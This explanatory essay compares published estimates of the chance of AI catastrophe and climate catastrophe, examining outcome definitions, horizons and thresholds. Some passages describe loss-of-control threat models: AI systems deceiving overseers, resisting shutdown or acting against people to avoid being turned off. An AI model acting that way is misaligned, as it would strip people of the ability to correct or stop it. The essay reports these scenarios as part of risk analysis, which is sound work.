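# Comparing the probability of AI catastrophe with the probability of climate catastrophe

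## The two risks and what a common scale requires

Most lists of threats to humanity include both artificial intelligence and climate change, and the people who write them often rank one above the other. The best-known ranking is by the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, so it includes a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the climate risk had since fallen and that developments in AI had not clearly raised or lowered its risk. He gave no new figures because none of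 the old ones had changed much.

Taken literally, Ord's two estimates make AI a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", a caveat that the forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes and finds surprisingly confident. If the AI figure is three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI is about eleven times as dangerous. If both errors run the other way, it is 900 times as dangerous. Errors of this size would not reverse the ranking, but a mismatch in what the two numbers measure could, and readers could not detect it from the numbers alone.

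### What the two risks are

Writers on AI risk describe three main routes to catastrophe. The most discussed is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. According to the report, this would require systems that are able to undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The propensity could come from training, since developers cannot fully predict what goals a system will acquire, and a system with the wrong goals might deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. The second route is misuse, in which people use a capable system to cause destruction, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure. The slowest route is a gradual loss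 of human influence, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without any system rebelling, and Ord's book calls it "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future".

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some cited by Bengio and colleagues think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The evidence from existing systems does not settle the matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that current systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a sceptical review, finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control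 scenarios, though it still recommends monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. These findings are compatible, because systems can show some of the abilities a catastrophe would require without making one likely. Most of the dispute among experts is about whether such abilities will lead to catastrophe.

Scientists have traced the path from cause to harm much further for climate change than for AI. Emissions add greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, the gases warm the planet, and the warming does damage. In 2025 the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual report, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Warming of more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels is now unavoidable. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*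 (2026) reports that current policies lead to about 2.8°C by 2100. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, lists the expected harms as droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines, disease and loss of species, with major effects on mortality worldwide.

For climate change to end civilisation, those harms would probably also have to cause a social breakdown. A disaster that interrupts power and food supplies can quickly make cities uninhabitable, and a society still recovering from one disaster has fewer resources to deal with the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh still considers total extinction a very high bar, even for several threats combined. He also reports that Kemp and colleagues make the contrary complaint that researchers have left the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored".

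### Where a probability comes from

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count how often something has happened. Geologists have dated the lava floods linked to past mass extinctions and found that one occurs every 20 to 30 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, used the human genus's long survival to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

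Past frequencies are of little use for estimating the probability of catastrophe from either AI or climate change, as Ord explained in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#72*. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of exposure to asteroids and volcanoes, which is good evidence that they rarely kill off a species like ours. That record provides almost no evidence about dangers that people have only just created. It is a little more informative about climate, because humans survived the end of the last glacial period some 12,000 years ago, when conditions changed radically across the globe. But that change was from colder conditions to roughly the present ones, so it provides little evidence about a world several degrees hotter than today's.

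A physical model can stand in for the missing record. To estimate the chance of staying below some level of warming, modellers run one path of emissions through a climate model many times. Each run uses different plausible values for the quantities they are unsure of, such as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They take the share of runs that stay below the limit as the probability. The UN report, for example, gives a 66 percent chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C if countries cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. The estimate is only as reliable as the model, but other scientists can inspect the model, rerun it and compare its earlier projections with the temperatures that followed.

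Without a record or a model, a probability can only express a person's degree of belief. The interview illustrates this with a die. Someone rolls it out of your sight, and you give a probability of 1 in 6 that it shows a two. Then you learn that the number is even, and your probability rises to 1 in 3. The die had already landed, so only your knowledge changed. Everyone with the same information should give the same probability for the die, but people with the same information give different probabilities for AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, as a subjective assessment with no standard method. It depends on what each person thinks about the pace of AI development, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of governments.

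Both of Ord's figures are degrees of belief, although models inform the climate one. Models can estimate how much warming emissions will cause and, with less confidence, some kinds of damage, but not the chance that civilisation ends. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly cause human extinction or an irrevocable collapse, and that studies of warming up to about 20°C still seemed to leave substantial habitable areas. His 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the possibility that the models have missed something. He gave nuclear winter as a precedent. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but the climatic effect that made them a plausible threat to humanity as a whole was not identified until the early 1980s. Physics does constrain the climate figure, however, much more than it constrains the AI figure.

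### Conditional probability

The 1 in 3 in the die example is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Ord built his AI estimate out of the same material. He gave a 50 percent chance that someone develops an AI more intelligent than humanity this century. *If that happens*, he gave a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future. The chance of both is the product:

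0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

Ord's 20 percent is the probability that humanity loses control to AI if smarter-than-human AI is developed. He gives that development a 50 percent chance, which makes the overall probability 10 percent. Someone who regards such AI as certain, and otherwise agrees with him, should therefore put the overall probability at 20 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of two even though both people agree on how dangerous the technology would be. Ord based his 50 percent partly on surveys of AI researchers and the public at the time of the book, and a newer forecast would change the overall probability even if nobody learned anything new about alignment.

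Climate figures often have a condition attached too, which is easily dropped when they are quoted. The 66 percent in the UN report applies only if countries make the cuts. Turning it into an unconditional forecast of warming would require an estimate of how likely they are to do so, which is a political judgement that no climate model supplies. Ord's 10 percent covers all possible futures, so it is not directly comparable with a figure that covers only the one in which countries make the cuts.

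### Five requirements of a fair comparison

A probability of AI catastrophe and a probability of climate catastrophe belong on a common scale only if they share

1. the outcome;
2. the horizon, that is, the date or number of years within which the outcome must happen;
3. the assumptions about future policy;
4. the rule for assigning causes;
5. the kind of probability.

Ord's pair does better on this list than most, since one person produced both numbers for one book. Both figures refer to existential catastrophe, but readers tend to take that to mean extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose review treats the two terms as interchangeable, reports Ord's AI figure as a 1 in 10 likelihood of extinction. Ord had told 80,000 Hours that he was not claiming AI to be an extinction risk, because an AI in charge of the future might well keep humans alive for its own purposes, though humanity would still have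 lost its potential. It is also unclear which AI risks the figure covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it might or might not include misuse and gradual disempowerment, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts gradual, permanent disempowerment on a separate branch from sudden catastrophe for this sort of reason. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only a seizure of control, his total for AI ought to be higher. The climate figure has no such gap, because it explicitly allows for mechanisms nobody has thought of.

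His two figures both cover a hundred years. Other published estimates run to 2100, cover a decade, or give no date at all. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has about a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years and about a 9.5 percent chance within a hundred. Two risks with this same annual chance would therefore appear to differ almost tenfold if one were estimated over ten years and the other over a hundred.

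Assumptions about policy matter because both risks depend on what people do about them. The UN projects 2.8°C of warming if current policies continue and 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges. Faster cuts would lower the figure further. Ord's estimates already allow for humanity recognising the dangers and responding, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. A comparison is misleading if it includes that response for one risk but not the other. This can happen by accident, because a climate forecast made today reflects decades of policy that has already lowered emissions, while an AI forecaster may assume, without saying so, that safety work will stay at its current level.

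A common scale also needs a rule for catastrophes with more than one cause. If a drought helps to start a war that goes nuclear, the deaths could be attributed to climate or to war. If a terrorist designs a pathogen with the help of a language model, they could be attributed to AI or to biology. No fact about the world determines which attribution is right. Ord's 1 in 1,000 counts only the catastrophes that climate change would cause directly. He made a separate and very rough guess of between 0.1 and 1 percent for its importance as a risk factor, something that raises the probability of other catastrophes. At the top of this range, climate change is one order of magnitude below his figure for AI instead of two. But AI could also make wars and pandemics more likely, so its indirect effects would have to be counted too. Totals that include indirect effects can't simply be added up, because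 the same catastrophe can appear in several of them.

Ord's two estimates are the same kind of probability, since each is his own degree of belief. A model's probability of passing 2°C and a researcher's P(doom) would be different kinds, even if both were 10 percent. Two probabilities of the same kind can still differ in how firm they are. Ord said that someone who put the AI risk at 2 percent would not be disagreeing with him by much, because in so uncertain an area a little evidence can change a person's estimate by a factor of five. His climate estimate can change too, and he considers that risk lower than he did in 2020, partly because climate scientists have since narrowed the range of climate sensitivity, which makes extreme warming appear less likely. This reason fits somewhat poorly with his remark that the 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects mechanisms the models leave out, unless those mechanisms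 are themselves more likely in a very hot world.

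## Published estimates that set the two risks side by side

Few works cover both AI and climate change. Besides Ord's table, two give numerical estimates for both risks: a 2015 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes better global governance, and a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. A 2024 assessment for the US government and a 2025 academic review also cover both risks, but neither gives a pair of probabilities that can be compared as a ratio.

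### Estimates with a number for each risk

The oldest of these works, Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, appeared in February 2015. Its main authors, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, estimated the probability of two outcomes for each risk. The worse one, which they called an infinite impact, is that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. That is close to an existential catastrophe, though it seems to leave out a future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of an AI. The lesser outcome, the infinite threshold, is a disaster that could start a chain of events leading to a collapse and then to an infinite impact.

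For extreme climate change, Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of crossing the threshold at 5 percent and the chance of an infinite impact at 0.01 percent. For AI, they gave a range of 0 to 10 percent for both outcomes because, they explained, most experts assumed that an AI capable of crossing the threshold would probably also be capable of the infinite impact. Global Challenges used a horizon of 200 years for climate change, compared with 100 for AI and every other risk, because the planet takes decades to respond fully to emissions and some effects, such as sea level rise, take millennia.

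On the printed figures, AI is between zero and 1,000 times as likely as climate change to cause an infinite impact. If the climate risk were spread evenly over the two centuries, half of it would fall in the first, and the upper limit would be about 2,000. For the threshold, the upper limit is only 2, or about 4 after the same adjustment. On the printed figures for the threshold, climate change is the larger risk whenever the AI figure is below 5 percent.

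Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI starts at zero, which makes it a weak estimate, and they were open about this. They wrote that their figures varied from rigorous calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI. Only a small group of people had offered AI probabilities by then, many of them with a passion for the subject.

Ord's 2020 table avoids both of these difficulties by using one outcome and one horizon. It puts climate change at 1 in 1,000, the same as each of nuclear war and all other environmental damage, and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Ord put the total risk at 1 in 6, with AI making up more than half. He asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, because he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. He allowed for an error of a factor of 3 either way. Errors of that size would leave AI well ahead of climate change,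 but could easily make either climate change or nuclear war the greater danger of the two.

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who signs up. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) divides each risk into steps. Forecasters first estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as a fall of at least 10 percent in the human population within a five-year period before 2100. They then estimate the chance that, if one occurs, a particular cause will be responsible, and the chance that a catastrophe with that cause will reduce the population by at least 95 percent.

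In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent and the chance that AI would be the cause at 37 percent. Tamay, who wrote the questions, grouped climate change with geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the planet, and in September 2024 forecasters gave the two together 5 percent. Multiplying the steps gives

AI: 0.30 × 0.37 = 0.111, or about 11 percent

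Climate change or geoengineering: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent.

On these figures, AI is about seven times as likely as climate change to cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The gap is much wider for near-extinction, meaning a 95 percent fall in population. Forecasters gave a climate catastrophe a 1 percent chance of becoming that severe, both in September 2024 and in August 2025. For an AI catastrophe, the Metaculus forecast fell from 65 percent to 22 percent between those dates. AI's chance of causing near-extinction is therefore 7.2 percent using the 2024 forecast and 2.4 percent using the 2025 one, or about 480 and 160 times the 0.015 percent chance for climate change.

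Nothing obvious happened in those eleven months to make an AI catastrophe so much more survivable. Only a few hundred people forecast on each question, so the change probably has more to do with who answered. The climate figure is also less certain than its steadiness suggests. It is the median of 188 forecasts, and their mean was 6.6 percent, so some forecasters must have thought near-extinction far more likely than 1 percent. The products also combine answers that different people gave on different dates, so they may not match any single forecaster's view.

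Even so, in both the Metaculus forecasts and Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates, most of the difference between the risks comes from how likely a catastrophe is to lead to something far worse. Forecasters on Metaculus thought AI was seven times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was 22 to 65 times as likely as a climate one to lead to near-extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong's climate figures imply that only 1 in 500 threshold disasters would lead to an infinite impact, whereas for AI they assumed that practically all would. If people would recover from an AI catastrophe about as well as from a climate one, the ratio between the risks would be much smaller, even if the forecasts of how likely each catastrophe is were correct.

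### Why Ord lowered one risk and not the other

In his 2024 talk, Ord divided the climate risk into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. He reported good news on the first two. Climate scientists had been using four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, and many of the direst predictions assume the highest one. By 2024 the world was clearly heading between the lowest two.

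The other improvement was a narrower estimate of climate sensitivity. For about forty years, scientists put the likely range at 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, has now narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and gives a 95 percent chance that the value is below 5°C. The narrower range makes both very mild and extreme outcomes less likely, and the existential risk comes mainly from the extreme ones.

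Ord distinguished between these two changes. People reduced the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and they learned from studying climate feedbacks that it had always been smaller than they thought. An estimate can therefore fall because of successful policy, better knowledge, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

On AI, Ord saw changes in both directions. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to pursue victory however an opponent tried to stop them. The book's main scenario, in which an AI pursues its own goals against human resistance, extends that behaviour to the real world. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents. They also learn from roughly a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people judge one another's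 actions. Ord concluded that the difficulty was now to make AI systems care about human values, rather than to give them enough information about those values. He also thought that training on human text might cause their abilities to level off near those of humans.

Language models need so much computing power that AI laboratories, once rather academic, had come to depend on corporate partners, who wanted products quickly. In 2023 the race to build advanced AI became a race between the largest companies in the world. Ord had long thought that racing gives developers a reason to neglect safety.

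The reassuring half of this account has held up poorly. Developers have since built capable agents out of language models, as Ord expected, and in some fields the models' abilities now exceed the human level. His view that the AI risk had not clearly moved is therefore best read as a judgement about early 2024. His reasons for lowering the climate risk have held up better.

### Assessments without a pair of numbers

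*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six hazards for the US government after Congress asked for a study of the next 30 years. RAND, the research organisation that produced the assessment, says it estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible". Estimates were feasible for the natural hazards. An asteroid about 3 kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. For nuclear war, the summary gives only a range of other people's estimates for this century, from negligible to more than 80 percent. It gives no number for pandemics or AI.

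Climate change falls in between. Willis and colleagues put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent. They wrote that such warming could have catastrophic results, but they did not estimate how likely those results would be if it occurred. They considered warming of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world.

They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on people's decisions about safety and use, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on which to base an estimate. A missing estimate is easy to misread as a low one, and their note on confidence ratings warns that low confidence is not a proxy for low probability. They list human disempowerment among the possible consequences of AI.

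Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each of the six hazards, such as how it could unfold, what it would do to people, societies and ecosystems, and how good the evidence is. They did not centre their work on probabilities because they would have had low confidence in any probability for a new or poorly understood risk, even one from structured questioning of experts. They also thought the hazards arise from processes so different that comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

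The first reason applies much more strongly to AI than to climate change, because climate models can supply at least part of the answer. The second is less persuasive. A probability does conceal how a hazard works, but an analyst can describe the process and also give the number. Without numbers, the assessment gives little help to a reader who wants to know which of two poorly understood hazards deserves more attention.

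The 2025 review from Cambridge has a similar imbalance for a different reason. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports only other people's estimates, and he found numbers for AI but mostly verbal judgements for climate change. For AI, he cites Ord's 1 in 10 and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. (Those percentages are shares of the researchers, though people sometimes quote them as probabilities of extinction.) For climate change, he cites Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who concluded that the direct risk of extinction appears very low.

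ÓhÉigeartaigh also mentions criticism by the philosopher David Thorstad, who considers Ord's climate estimate too high. If Thorstad is right about climate and Ord is right about AI, the risk from AI is more than 100 times the risk from climate change. In the other direction, the review includes a climate model in which the low clouds that shade the oceans break up at a very high concentration of carbon dioxide, about 1,300 parts per million, and add some 8°C of warming. The modellers stressed how uncertain this is, but such possibilities make it difficult to turn a verbal "very low" into a number.

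Newer publications do not always give a probability either. The climate chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) emphasises tipping points, beyond which a change in a natural system becomes self-sustaining. According to the foundation, coral reefs have already passed theirs and may cease to function as ecosystems within a decade. This is evidence of serious harm, but deriving a probability of civilisational collapse from it would take many further steps.

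### How far the estimates agree

The table sets the figures out with their outcomes and horizons. The ratios are simple divisions, with no correction for unequal horizons.

| Source | Outcome | Horizon | Method | AI | Climate change | AI divided by climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges, 2015 | Infinite impact | 100 years for AI, 200 for climate | Authors' selection from existing estimates | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0–1,000 |
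| Global Challenges, 2015 | Infinite threshold | 100 years for AI, 200 for climate | Authors' selection from existing estimates | 0–10% | 5% | 0–2 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | One person's judgement | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2024 | Population falls by 10% or more within five years | 2100 | Product of public forecasts | 11% | 1.5%, including geoengineering | 7 |
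| Metaculus, 2024 and 2025 | Population falls by 95% or more | Catastrophe begins by 2100 | Product of public forecasts | 2.4–7.2% | 0.015%, including geoengineering | 160–480 |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Global catastrophe or extinction | 30 years | Review of evidence | No number | Under 1% for warming above 4°C; no number for catastrophe | None |
| ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025 | Human extinction | Varies with the estimate cited | Review of other people's estimates | Ord's 10% and survey results | "Very low" | None |

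For extinction and outcomes close to it, the sources that estimate both risks give AI a higher probability than climate change, with the partial exception of the 2015 report, whose range includes an AI risk of zero. The ratio of AI risk to climate risk is 100 in Ord's estimates, 160 to 480 in the Metaculus forecasts, and 1,000 at the top of the 2015 range. For disasters that most people would survive, the ratio drops to 7 on Metaculus and to at most 2 in the 2015 report, which also allows that climate change may be the greater risk.

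The three sources that agree on the order overlap a good deal. Armstrong and Ord both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Global Challenges lists Ord among the contributors to the 2015 report, along with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2025 review. The Metaculus forecasters are a separate group, but by 2024 any of them could have read Ord's book. The order may still be correct, but these sources support it less than three independent investigations would.

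### The missing climate row

Larger groups of forecasters have estimated the risk from AI without estimating the risk from climate change. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) debated the risks up to 2100. The published table of causes has rows for AI, nuclear, biological and non-anthropogenic risks (those not caused by humans), but none for climate change. A climate catastrophe would count towards the tournament's total for all causes, but subtracting the listed causes would not isolate it, because the remainder would also include every other unlisted danger.

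Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford about AI, nanotechnology, war, pandemics and nuclear terrorism, but not climate change. The median respondent gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction before 2100 from all causes, and 5 percent from AI.

Anyone who wants a ratio from either study must therefore take the climate figure from another source, and that choice can affect the ratio more than the AI forecast does. The 5 percent from the 2008 survey is 50 times Ord's 0.1 percent for climate change and 500 times Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01 percent. The survey figure is the probability of extinction by 2100, whereas Ord's covers any existential catastrophe over a hundred years and Pamlin and Armstrong's covers an infinite impact over two hundred. Using the RAND figure of 1 percent would give a ratio of only five, but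 it would compare human extinction with a temperature rise of 4°C.

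## What counts as a catastrophe

Published definitions of a catastrophe range from 51 people seriously injured in one incident to the loss of humanity's whole future. The lowest thresholds come from laws on AI, and the highest from research on human extinction. Some writers on climate change use a level of warming instead of a death toll. A forecaster's choice of definition can change whether AI or climate change is rated more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the world stay the same.

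### Legal thresholds for AI

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is a law on the most advanced AI models, which it calls frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

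- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

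Other American lawmakers have adopted the same numbers. New York's original law, signed in December 2025, covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people. In March 2026 the state replaced this with California's definition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, also uses 50 people or $1 billion. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic does too, and would let the government block a model only if the danger reached about that level.

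A low threshold makes sense in these laws, because they determine which dangers a company must assess and disclose, and regulators want to hear about dangers long before they threaten the world. But it is too low to be useful for comparing AI with climate change. The death of a tenth of humanity, a common threshold in forecasting, would be about 800 million deaths, or 16 million times California's 50. Weather disasters routinely pass California's threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard*, an online summary of climate and nature risks, reports that events causing over $1 billion in losses or more than 10,000 deaths increased in 2024. If California's threshold applied to climate change, the probability of a catastrophe in any given year would be close to 100 percent, even allowing for how hard it is to blame a particular storm on warming.

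### Thresholds for climate change

*Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British actuarial profession, describes warming above 2°C as catastrophic and as likely before 2050 unless the world changes course. The RAND assessment also describes 2°C of warming as likely, but not as a global catastrophe, so the two reports differ mainly in what they call a catastrophe.

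The actuaries take the word from a five-step severity scale they published in 2025 with the University of Exeter. The scale is part of a framework called Planetary Solvency, which applies insurers' methods for avoiding insolvency to the natural systems that support society. Three of the scale's five columns have numerical thresholds.

| Level | Deaths | Loss of GDP | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
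| Limited | At least 1% of humanity (over 80 million) | At least 1% | Below 1.5°C, with limited overshoot |
| Severe | At least 5% (over 400 million) | At least 5% | Held to 1.5°C after an overshoot |
| Decimation | Over 10% (over 800 million) | Over 10% | Held to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | At least 25% (over 2 billion) | Over 25% | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | At least 50% (over 4 billion) | At least 50% | 3°C or more |

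The other two columns describe in words the damage to nature and to society. At the catastrophic level, for example, heat and water stress force billions of people to migrate.

Each column of the table is a separate scale, to be read downwards. A shared label means only that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) regards two outcomes as similarly severe. In a note accompanying its *Planetary Solvency*, the IFoA warns against reading the bottom row as a claim that 3°C of warming by 2050 would kill over 4 billion people. The note compares the labels to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a degree of organ failure may both be "critical" without one causing the other. The IFoA did not plot a path for deaths because it found too little research on mass mortality from interacting climate, nature and social risks.

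Global Tipping Points does estimate likelihoods for some of the other columns, and they differ widely. It rates catastrophic warming before 2050 as "highly likely", which means at least 90 percent on the dashboard's scale, and economic losses at the decimation or catastrophic level as "possible", or 40 to 60 percent. It gives no probability for deaths. A headline about the chance of catastrophic climate change by 2050 could therefore use a figure of at least 90 percent or one near 50 percent, and neither would be an estimate of how many people are likely to die. The dashboard is labelled illustrative, so the percentages are rough.

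The labels "decimation" and "catastrophic", with their death thresholds of 10 and 25 percent, match those proposed by Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Climate Endgame*, which calls for research into the worst climate outcomes. Kemp and colleagues also require that the disaster severely disrupt critical global systems such as food. They chose 10 percent to represent a loss with historical precedent and 25 percent to represent one without, and they admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They criticized earlier work for describing warming above 5°C as "beyond catastrophic" before anyone had settled what catastrophic climate change meant.

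Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. The actuaries' "extreme" level is also 3°C, but by 2050. The UN expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, which is close to the first definition but far from the second.

### A tenth of humanity, extinction and lost potential

Researchers who compare several risks usually count deaths. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The Metaculus questions instead use a 10 percent fall in population, which is a somewhat harder threshold to reach. More than 100 million babies are born each year, so a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity over five years while the population fell by considerably less.

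An existential catastrophe can leave any number of survivors, because the definition concerns humanity's long-term potential. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, considers this definition unworkable. How people define that potential depends on their values, and Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then settle those values through a "Long Reflection", a worldwide discussion that might last centuries. Kemp sees a paradox in asking people to reduce the risks to humanity's potential before they can define it.

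He also objects to an older definition of existential catastrophe, which covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Later writers tied that potential to technological maturity, meaning the greatest feasible control over nature and the highest feasible economic output. On that reading, a society that deliberately limited its growth to protect the environment would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it lived well.

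The paradox is less damaging than it sounds. Extinction would destroy humanity's potential on almost any account of it, and so would a permanent collapse that left a few miserable survivors. People can work to prevent both before they agree on the best future. Kemp's objection is stronger for outcomes between these and a good future, such as a comfortable life under permanent AI control. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of that outcome and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe if only one of them counts it as a catastrophe.

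"Collapse" also has more than one definition. Kemp and colleagues define societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure with a fast, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the society's identity. According to Kemp, MacAskill defines the collapse of civilisation as the loss of the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. If most states failed in this way but the survivors could still make most of that technology, it would count as societal collapse under the first definition but not as the collapse of civilisation under the second.

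### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

The XPT provides a real example, with nuclear weapons in place of climate change. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 4% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.074% | 0.38% |

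By these estimates, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Both can be true if an AI catastrophe is much more likely to kill almost everyone. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2 percent of nuclear ones. These percentages are rough, because medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly.

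The forecasters' arguments help explain the difference. Some thought an AI might act against people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources people need to survive. Either process could continue until nobody was left, whereas nothing comparable would keep a nuclear war going. Others replied that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

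The reversal also depends on whose forecasts are used. The AI experts in the tournament gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. Both figures are far above the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons, so anyone who trusts the experts on AI and the superforecasters on nuclear war would rank AI above nuclear war at either threshold.

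The XPT has no forecasts for climate change, so the next table uses hypothetical numbers to show how the same thing could happen. **These numbers do not estimate either risk.** Each is the probability that, by 2100, one disaster or a series of linked disasters kills at least the stated number of people.

| Deaths | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 64% | 16% |
| At least 10 million | 16% | 8% |
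| At least 100 million | 4% | 4% |
| At least 1 billion | 1% | 2% |
| All 8 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Each column traces a curve that falls as the death toll rises. The climate probability drops to a quarter with every tenfold increase in deaths, while the AI probability drops only to a half. If *k* is the number of tenfold increases above 1 million, the curves are

climate change: 0.64 ÷ 4ᵏ

AI: 0.16 ÷ 2ᵏ.

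The two probabilities are equal when 2ᵏ = 4, so *k* = 2 and the curves cross at 100 million deaths. Analysts who agree about both risks can therefore rank them in opposite orders if they use different thresholds. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, climate change is twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but with a threshold of 1 billion, AI is twice as likely.

The curves cross because the climate curve starts higher and falls faster. There is some reason to think the real curves have similar shapes. Deadly weather disasters already happen, which raises the climate curve at the low end, and several groups' estimates make the AI curve nearly flat at the high end. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the estimate was 5 percent both for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction. But the evidence does not establish where the real curves cross. Forecasters on Metaculus already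 rate AI as more likely than climate change to cause a 10 percent fall in population, so any crossing would have to come at a smaller disaster. The 2015 Global Challenges figures are consistent with a crossing at a much higher severity.

### What the definitions leave out

A five-year window excludes deaths that accumulate slowly. Suppose warming caused 10 million extra deaths every year for 80 years. The total would be 800 million, a tenth of the present population, but it would not meet the XPT's definition of a catastrophe because no five-year period would contain more than 50 million deaths, or about 0.6 percent of humanity.

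A toll of that size is less far-fetched than it may seem. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. Those deaths came from air pollution, not warming, but they show that millions of people can die each year without anyone treating it as a global catastrophe.

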